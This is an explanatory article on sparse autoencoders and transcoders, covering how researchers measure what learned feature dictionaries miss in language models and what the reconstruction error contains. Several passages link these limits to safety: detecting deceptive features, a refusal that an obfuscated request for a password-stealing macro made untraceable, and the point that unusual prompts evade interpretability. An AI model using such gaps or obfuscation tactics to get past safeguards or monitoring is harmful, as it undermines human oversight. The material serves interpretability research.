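# What learned feature dictionaries leave out of a language model

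## What a feature dictionary is, and three senses of completeness

A feature dictionary is a list of directions, learned from data, that researchers use to describe the internal state of a neural network. They rewrite that state, a long row of unlabelled numbers, as a sum of a few entries from the list. They hope each entry stands for something a person can name, such as legal language, a programming error or the Golden Gate Bridge. The best-known tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rebuild the larger network's state from a few active entries. Dictionaries published for large language models still leave out a sizeable part of that state, and researchers disagree about whether a dictionary could ever be complete. It is also unclear what "complete" would mean, because people have wanted at least three different things from a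 complete dictionary.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure as follows. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the vector as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. This running total, the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

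An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. It represents more than that token, because the attention part of each layer copies in information from other positions in the text.

No single number in the residual stream need mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and end up with a model that behaves identically although all its individual numbers have changed. So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature, that is, each property it keeps track of, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as a sum. If the features have values v₁, v₂, v₃ and directions g₁, g₂, g₃, and so on, the activation is

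x = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + v₃g₃ + …

Only this last step is linear; recognizing that the text is in French may take any amount of nonlinear computation. Word-vector arithmetic is a classic piece of evidence for linear representation: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The formula makes the definition of a feature look more settled than it is. Elhage and colleagues struggled to find a satisfactory definition, considered three, and tentatively preferred one.

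A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model could plausibly use far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store the extra features by letting feature directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often nonzero, but stored more, with some overlap, when features were rarely nonzero.

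For example, a single number can represent two features if positive values stand for feature A and negative values for feature B. A ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) reads off A when applied to the number, and B when applied to its negation. This fails only when A and B are active together, which seldom happens if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the features become rarer, the ReLU recovers nearly all the variance of both, while any purely linear readout misses at least half.

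It is reasonable to assume that features are rare in language. Models hold information about modestly famous people, and Elhage and colleagues point out that these people's names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. The researchers left open how far their toy-model results carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, one can try to recover the list from the activations alone. This old problem is called dictionary learning. In the autumn of 2023, two papers reported applying SAEs to it in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used mainly two small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used a transformer with one layer.

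An SAE has two parts. In the general form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with the symbols simplified, they are

encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E and produces a much longer list z, with one value for each latent. A latent is one entry of the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the few latents still active. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

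loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up for sparsity. The common variants differ in σ and S:

- ReLU: σ replaces negative values with zero, and S is the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty).
- TopK: σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is necessary.
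- JumpReLU: σ keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and S counts the active latents.

In the L1 version, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (2, 3, 5), and a dictionary of five latents with the directions

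(1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0).

Set the offsets to zero and use the same directions in the encoder as in the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The dot products of x with the five directions are 2, 5.8, −2, −0.6 and −3.6. The ReLU zeroes the three negative values, which leaves two active latents, and the decoder returns

x̂ = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5.8 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3.48, 4.64).

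The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0, −0.48, 0.36). Its squared length is 0.36, about 1% of x's squared length of 38.

A sixth latent pointing along (0, −0.8, 0.6) would remove this error. But suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each active latent, as it might be in a JumpReLU SAE. Activating the sixth latent would then reduce the squared error by 0.36 and add 0.5 to the penalty. An SAE can therefore reach the minimum of its loss and still leave some error.

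A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token (k in a TopK SAE). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and kept L0 below 300. Width includes useless latents, and roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

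Much of the literature confusingly uses "feature" for both the latents in a dictionary and the features in the model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two mathematically. They suppose that the model has unknown true directions, and they want a dictionary in which every true direction has a close match, but minimising the loss doesn't guarantee this. One of their latents fires mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". Two other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The model might have one apostrophe feature or three, and we can't tell which by counting latents, especially as latents tend to split into narrower ones when the dictionary gets wider.

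A transcoder is similar to an SAE and also uses a few active latents, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the computation that the layer performs, whereas an SAE describes the vector that the layer holds.

### The hope of a complete list

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, also gave a safety motive for this work. People would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Machine learning ordinarily measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, and a good average doesn't show that a model will never do something. Elhage and colleagues thought a promising approach would be to identify every feature in the model and go through the whole list. Researchers could then make claims about all the basic units of the network's computation, and perhaps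 catch dangers nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues, crediting that paper, call the idea "enumerative safety".

Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. If the features lined up with neurons, listing the neurons would be enough. Even if they didn't, but their directions were perpendicular, one could find a feature, subtract it, and move on to the next. In superposition the directions overlap, so subtracting one feature also removes part of the features it overlaps with. This is why researchers are interested in dictionary learning, which tries to find all the directions together.

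A footnote qualifies the proposal. Elhage and colleagues had in mind something subtler than checking that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, since a model that represents the world will have to represent its unsavoury parts too. Researchers might instead check, for instance, that the features connected with deception take no part in certain circuits (the paths by which some features bring about others). Olah (2023) restated the hope the following May in *Interpretability Dreams*. He wrote that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over that gets at "all model behavior" in some sense, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

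### What "complete" could mean

A dictionary is complete in reconstruction if it rebuilds every activation without error. It is complete in features if every feature of the model has a matching latent. It is complete in behaviour if it accounts for everything the model would do in any context it could be given. A context is all the input before the model's next output. Enumerative safety is an attempt to get from completeness in features to completeness in behaviour. The SAE loss measures reconstruction only as an average over sampled activations.

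A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still miss the model's features. This can be shown with a version of an example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from neuroscience. Suppose a model's only inputs are sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours, and it represents each object as the sum of a shape feature and a colour feature. The model has eight features. A dictionary with sixteen latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle" or "blue square", reconstructs every activation exactly but has no latent for "red" or "triangle". Sparsity favours this wrong dictionary because it needs only one active latent per object, while a dictionary of the true features would need two.

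An experiment on trained networks gives a reason to take this seriously. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, and these scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the latents match anything the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models favoured the former.

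A complete list of features also doesn't determine a model's behaviour. Imagine two models that are identical up to layer 20 and differ only after it. At layer 20, both have a feature for "this request is dangerous" and another for "the user claims to be a doctor". In one model, the later layers produce a refusal whenever the danger feature is active, while in the other they do so only if the doctor feature is inactive. Every input produces the same layer-20 activations in both models, so the same dictionary works for both. Even if it lists every feature at that layer and reconstructs every activation perfectly, it doesn't show which model will help a self-described doctor with a dangerous request.

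Extending the dictionary to the later layers would help, because the difference between the two models would then show up as a difference in activations, but only on the inputs that somebody runs. Knowing about other inputs requires the rules by which features activate one another, and a list of features doesn't contain those. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, about the deception-related latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

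People who build dictionaries want more than low error. Bricken and colleagues wanted to be able to say when each latent fires and how changing it affects later layers, and they wanted the latents together to explain a significant portion of what the layer does. A dictionary that passed these tests on a broad sample of text would be worth having, but safety claims require more. Elhage and colleagues wanted accounts that hold across the full distribution of inputs and outside it, which tests on sampled text cannot establish by themselves.

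The unexplained remainder is everything in the model's computation that the dictionary does not account for. It includes reconstruction error, features that no latent matches, and interactions that no list of latents describes. Reconstruction error is the easiest of these to measure because it takes one subtraction per token.

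## How much a dictionary leaves out, by four measures

That subtraction gives one error vector per token, and researchers have reduced millions of these vectors to a usable number in four ways. They compare the error with the variance of the activations, run the model on the reconstructions to see how much worse it predicts text, trace how much of the influence on an output passes through latents, or count the prompts for which they get a satisfying explanation. The results vary widely, and the same GPT-4 dictionary scores 98% on one scale and 10% on another.

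### Variance of the activations

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary with a very crude guess, which is to predict the average activation x̄ for every token:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Both averages run over a large sample of tokens. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that does no better than the crude guess has an FVU of 1. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

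How large the error looks depends on the baseline. In the made-up example of the previous section, the reconstruction error had a squared length of 0.36, about 1% of the squared length of the activation (2, 3, 5). Suppose the average activation is (2, 3, 4). Guessing the average gives a squared error of only 1 on this token, and the dictionary's error is 36% of that. When activations share a large common component, a dictionary can get most of their length right by learning little more than the average, but its FVU will still be close to 1.

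Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. This figure applies only to the model's middle layer. A wider dictionary or a higher L0 would normally lower the FVU.

The same kind of ratio works for transcoders, with a layer's output in place of x. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of transformer layers that process each token position separately) of two Anthropic models. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

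The percentages for these transcoders are shares of what the MLPs add to the residual stream, averaged over layers, while the 35% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is a share of everything the residual stream holds at one point. The figures therefore don't show that the transcoders leave out less.

Preprocessing can also change the result. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) rescaled every activation to length one before computing the error, which stops a few tokens with very long activations from dominating the average. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by a single constant, which cancels out of the ratio and leaves the long activations as dominant as before.

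### Loss after splicing in the reconstruction

FVU treats all errors of the same length alike, regardless of their effect on the rest of the model. To measure how much the missing part matters for prediction, researchers run the model up to the dictionary's layer, replace each activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on the reconstructions. Then they compute the model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Imperfect reconstructions normally raise the loss.

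A rise of, say, 0.2 means little by itself. Many papers therefore compare it with the rise that follows when one destroys the activation altogether, which is called ablation:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

The share of loss a dictionary recovers depends on the ablation used as the baseline. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average activation. For example, a model's loss might rise from 2.0 to 2.2 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation. If zero ablation raises the loss to 12, the dictionary recovers 9.8 of the 10 points added by ablation, or 98%. If mean ablation raises it to 6, the dictionary recovers 3.8 of 4 points, or 95%. The unrecovered share more than doubles, from 2% to 5%, for the same dictionary and model.

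Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores computed with zero ablation to scores computed with mean ablation. They note that two benchmark papers by Karvonen and colleagues use zero ablation, while Makelov and colleagues argue for mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had a more basic objection to zero ablation. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, which raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. They trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. By zero ablation, it recovers 98.2% of the loss, a figure they give only in a footnote, "for completeness".

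They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. With the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss of the imaginary model above from 2.2 to 2.0. Splicing in the dictionary raises it back to 2.2, which is a drop of 90% on the compute scale but only 2% on the zero-ablation scale. The 2% is small because the zero-ablation scale runs up to a loss of 12, and most of that range is worse than any trained language model would do.

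The compute figure is easier to take seriously, but it has limitations. Calculating it requires the curve that relates loss to compute for the model family, which outsiders often don't have. Two models with equal average loss can also differ in what they do well. A spliced GPT-4 might keep knowledge that no smaller model has but fail at something a smaller model does easily. Gao and colleagues' result is also for a dictionary at only one layer, and it doesn't cover long documents or conversations because all their experiments used contexts of only 64 tokens.

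The average loss can also hide changes, because a reconstruction may lower the probability of the right token in some places and raise it in others, and these changes partly cancel. So some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, also measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after splicing. The divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is never negative, so changes in different places can't cancel.

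### Paths through a circuit

Splicing measures how much a dictionary preserves at one layer, but people who study circuits want to follow a computation through many layers. Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder to do this. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP with its reconstruction to get a "replacement model."

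For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Agreement was low partly because each layer of the replacement model works from the flawed output of the layers before it, so errors compound.

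To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran the original model on it, recorded the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and added that difference back in as a constant correction. They also froze the attention patterns (which positions attend to which others, and how strongly) and the normalisation factors at their values from this run. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, it does so only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

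The researchers then draw the computation as an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the possible output tokens, and the corrections. The correction nodes, called error nodes, have arrows going out to later nodes but none coming in, and they have no interpretation. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so every arrow has a definite weight.

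Two scores summarise how much the error nodes matter. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues first discard the signs of the weights and rescale them so that the arrows into each node sum to one. They define the strength of a path as the product of the weights along it. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is an entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + …

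where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. Traced back from the output as far as it will go, every path ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of the total strength that belongs to paths starting at the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes each node's direct inputs, finds the share that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

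For an example prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

This can happen in an idealised chain where every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes and 80% from the node before it. Completeness is then 0.80 for a chain of any length, but the share of influence that goes back to the prompt is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the chain has two steps and only 0.41 if it has four. Actual path lengths differ in roughly this way. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

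The cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, and it isn't clear that this makes its description more accurate. In the capital-cities example, the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these into latents at the first layer, which makes its graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another in the per-layer graph, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model really does this, the cross-layer graph leaves out a real part of the computation despite its better score.

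The scores also depend on how much of the graph is kept. Full graphs are too large to inspect, so the researchers prune them and count the pruned nodes as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, has its own versions of both scores, in which only latents that the user has grouped count towards the explained part, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Reports of completeness therefore need to specify which graph was scored.

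Some omissions affect neither score and could remain even in a graph with no error nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the interesting step, which is that attention selected that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because the correct option was labelled "B", but not how the model works out which option is correct.

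Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the paths are real by removing each latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measuring how much the later latents changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The path scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which latents matter, but are less reliable for long chains of cause and effect.

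### Removing the error nodes

Another way to judge the importance of error nodes is to delete them and see whether the model can still do a task. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with ordinary SAEs and subject-verb agreement. Take "The dogs that the farmer owns". The model should give "bark" a higher score than "barks", although the nearest noun is singular. Let m be the gap between the two scores. A circuit C is a small set of latents and error nodes, and one tests it by replacing everything outside it with average values:

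faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by averages. The formula has the same structure as loss recovered, with a task score in place of the loss. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness in the small model Pythia-70M with all the error nodes removed, and again with only those from attention and MLP outputs removed. *RelP* (2025) repeats the test with the same dictionaries but a different method of finding circuits. In both papers, removing the errors in the residual stream severely damages performance, while removing those from attention and MLP outputs does much less harm. But the errors can't do the task alone, since Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's performance by removing just a few nodes from the circuit while keeping all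 the errors.

Later experiments on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, complicate the natural interpretation that the residual-stream errors contain features the task requires and the dictionaries missed. When the researchers removed these errors at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still removed, they reset about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their values in an undisturbed run, and faithfulness rose to around 0.8. So the dictionaries have latents for much of what the task eventually needs, and the model seems to use the errors in earlier layers largely to compute those latents.

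This does not make the errors dispensable, because the researchers had to copy the latents' values from a run in which the errors were present. The errors must contain some information about the particular sentence, since inserting the errors from a sentence with a plural subject into a run on the matching singular sentence shifted the model towards the plural verb. They might carry intermediate results that no earlier dictionary has a latent for. Removing them might also make the later layers malfunction by giving them an activation unlike any they normally receive. These results are preliminary and come from a single grammatical task.

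The same experiments showed that faithfulness is unreliable on prompts where the model gives the right verb only a slightly higher probability than the wrong one. On these prompts, m(M) is close to m(∅), so the denominator is close to zero and faithfulness can take extreme values. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness was 0.83 over all prompts but 0.53 over those where the model gave the right verb a clearly higher probability. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

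### Prompts explained

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This figure has no formula, and the researchers decided what counted as satisfying, so another team could get a different fraction from the same graphs. They also chose the prompts, which aren't a random sample of what people ask Claude. Ameisen and colleagues stress that even the circuits they present describe only part of the computation, because the graphs contain error nodes and the paper's diagrams show only some of the other nodes. They deliberately didn't score these simplified diagrams, which often omit necessary but boring parts, such as latents indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

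The estimate is vague, but it comes closer than the other measures to showing how often these methods work, which is what a user would want to know. It also takes in failures that the scores miss, including the frozen attention patterns and the role of inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model makes up facts about someone, one has to explain why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but an attribution graph by default contains only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works only if one already has an idea of what to compare.

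Error nodes sometimes keep researchers from tracing a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing macro, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt is unlike most of the text the transcoder was trained on. But the example is discouraging for safety, because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

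### Why none of the figures converts into another

Most of these measures were still in use in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses faithfulness on the subject-verb task, and allows error nodes into the circuit if they have enough influence. It also reports a "completeness", but this is unrelated to the completeness of an attribution graph. It follows Marks and colleagues, who remove the circuit and test how well the rest of the model does the task. Shi and colleagues' comparison of metrics, published in September 2026, covers reconstruction error, explained variance, loss recovered and KL divergence, but not the share of prompts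 explained.

The four measures quantify different things, so their results are not estimates of a single percentage of the model that we understand. FVU and loss, for example, can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders. Suppose activations vary along just two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and the later layers use only the second. A dictionary that perfectly captures only the first direction has an FVU of 1%, but splicing it in removes everything the later layers need. A dictionary that perfectly captures only the second has an FVU of 99% but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

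Real dictionaries are less extreme, and in some conditions FVU predicts loss well. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. But the relationship depended on the type of SAE: on GPT-2 small, TopK dictionaries raised loss less than other types with the same squared error. The relationship could also fail to hold when the researchers changed k after training. Any conversion from squared error to loss therefore applies only to a particular family of dictionaries.

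A direction with high variance and almost no effect seems to exist in practice. Shi and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues (2024) took the highest-variance direction at one point in a model and replaced its value with the value from a different text. This made almost no difference, except at the first token. An SAE trained in the ordinary way had assigned 593 latents to this direction, while an SAE trained "end to end", to preserve the model's output, had assigned it two. Those 593 latents would have improved the first dictionary's FVU but barely improved its loss.

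Path scores can't be converted into loss either. A local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly because its error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so its loss recovered would be 100% however bad the transcoder was. For the "telephone" prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs both reproduce the output exactly, although their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. Explained variance is also a poor guide to path scores. *CLT-Forge* reports a completeness of 0.95 and a clearly lower explained variance, and pruning changes completeness but not explained variance.

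An average over tokens cannot determine the share of prompts that a researcher could explain with the dictionary. A loss recovered of 98% could reflect slight damage everywhere, or perfect reconstruction of ordinary text and complete failure on a small class of strange inputs. In the first case, a researcher might be able to explain most prompts roughly. In the second, the failures could include the prompts that matter most for safety.

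Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide the most striking evidence that small components can matter (Shi and colleagues also describe the experiment). For every token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed how small changes to the activation affect the model's probability of producing that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this over many contexts to get one direction per token. They also made vectors for a number of concepts by taking the model's activation on "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. Then they split each concept vector into the part that a combination of 16 token directions could best reproduce and the remainder. The first part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variance.

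The researchers tested the two parts in a task where the model had to name a member of a category. When they swapped the small part for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. This happened in 5% of trials when they swapped the remainder, which holds well over 90% of the variance, and in 88% when they swapped the token directions themselves. A description that kept only the small part would therefore have an FVU of about 0.93 on these vectors, but would still keep most of the effect they tested.

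There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 16 directions is somewhat arbitrary. The method relies on a linear approximation, so it can't detect effects that the approximation leaves out. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. The task also somewhat favours the small part, because it scores the words a model produces, and the directions in the small part were chosen for their effect on those words. Finally, the experiment didn't test whether an SAE's reconstruction would lose this part of the activation. Few latents point in the same directions, but a sum of several latents might still reproduce it.

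## What the reconstruction error is made of

Two dictionaries can have the same FVU for different reasons. One might lack latents for thousands of features, while the other has a latent for every feature but gets the features' strengths slightly wrong. The first case is much worse for someone checking a model for dangerous concepts, because the concept they are looking for could be missing. Some researchers have therefore studied the error vectors themselves to find out how much of the error is noise and how much is content, meaning information that the model has computed and the dictionary has missed.

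Calling the reconstruction error "noise" means that it is either patternless variation in the activations or a mistake by the SAE that corresponds to nothing in the model. The error is still deterministic, because an SAE is a fixed function and the same activation always produces the same error.

### Three possible sources

Engels and colleagues, who call the unexplained variance "dark matter", start from a weakened version of the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that only part of the activation is a sparse sum of features:

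x = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + v₃g₃ + … + dense(x)

Suppose the SAE has learned the m most common features, but with slightly wrong directions ĝ and values v̂. Leaving out the offsets, the error then has three parts:

error = unlearned + dense(x) + introduced

unlearned = vₘ₊₁gₘ₊₁ + vₘ₊₂gₘ₊₂ + …

introduced = (v₁g₁ − v̂₁ĝ₁) + … + (vₘgₘ − v̂ₘĝₘ)

Unlearned features are the most hopeful explanation for the error, because a wider dictionary could in principle learn them. Dead latents never fire, so they don't distort the reconstruction, but they increase this part of the error by leaving fewer latents to represent other features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but most were dead, so it was in practice much narrower.

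Dense structure is whatever varies on most tokens and in many directions at once. It could be patternless or something the model uses constantly, but either way a sparse code stores it poorly. If some variation is spread evenly over 3,000 directions, then 60 perpendicular latents capture only 2% of it on average, and choosing the best 60 for each token still misses most of it. Even a feature with only one direction may be left out if it is active on most tokens. A latent for it would incur the sparsity penalty almost every time, so, as Shi and colleagues note, the SAE's loss may be lower without it. They also stress that the dense component is a proposal, and nobody has isolated it in a trained model.

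The best-known kind of introduced error is shrinkage, which the L1 penalty causes. If a latent has exactly the right direction and a true value of v, the loss (v − z)² + λz is lowest at z = v − λ/2. For example, if v is 5.8 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at 5.3. The penalty shrinks every active latent this way, so the reconstruction is systematically too short. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs mostly avoid the problem because their losses don't penalise large values.

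Two measurements of shrinkage in Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google published for its Gemma 2 models, seem to conflict but can both be right. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found that the error was lowest when all the reconstructions were rescaled by a single factor close to one, so they concluded that there was very little shrinkage. If a reconstruction misses a fifth of the activation's squared length, and the missing part is perpendicular to what it captures, the reconstruction is about 10% shorter than the activation (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), but lengthening it would increase the error.

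An encoder can also activate the wrong latents. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. If the activation is (5, 0), only the first feature is present, but the dot products are 5 and 3, so both latents fire and the reconstruction is (6.8, 2.4). The error has a length of 3 even though both directions are correct. A threshold above 3 would turn off the second latent here, but it would also turn it off when the second feature is present alone with a value of 2. A separately trained encoder matrix can fix this example, but it can't prevent all such mistakes when latents far outnumber dimensions.

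Engels and colleagues tested how much a better encoder would reduce the error. They kept the directions of several Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation separately, using the same number of latents as the original encoder. This reduced the FVU by only 3 to 5%, so poor encoding, or at least the part that gradient pursuit can correct, accounts for a small part of the error.

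### Predicting the error from the activation

To learn more about the rest, Engels and colleagues asked how well a linear function of the activation could predict the error. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct, and had about 247,000 activations left. For each of 329 published SAEs, they used 150,000 activations to find the matrix B that minimises the average of

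‖Bx − error‖²

(plus an offset), and tested it on the other 97,000. The score is R², the share of variance that the prediction explains.

A linear map B predicted the error from the activation with an R² of 0.15 to 0.72, where about 0 would mean no linear relationship. R² was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. Shrinkage can't explain most of this relationship. If B only undid shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

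Engels and colleagues write in their abstract that "about half of the error vector itself" is linearly predictable, which is less precise than their result. They computed R² separately for each coordinate of the error vector and took the plain average. As Shi and colleagues point out, that average needn't equal the share of the error's total variance that B predicts. For example, an error vector might have two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1. If B predicts the second perfectly and the first not at all, the average R² is 0.5, but B has predicted 1% of the total variance. If B predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all, the average is still 0.5, but B has predicted 99%. The average also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. "About half" also leaves out the wide range across SAEs.

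Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error's squared length, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95 that was highest in the middle layers. The whole activation was a much better predictor than the token, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss, except in the first few layers, where the token alone did better.

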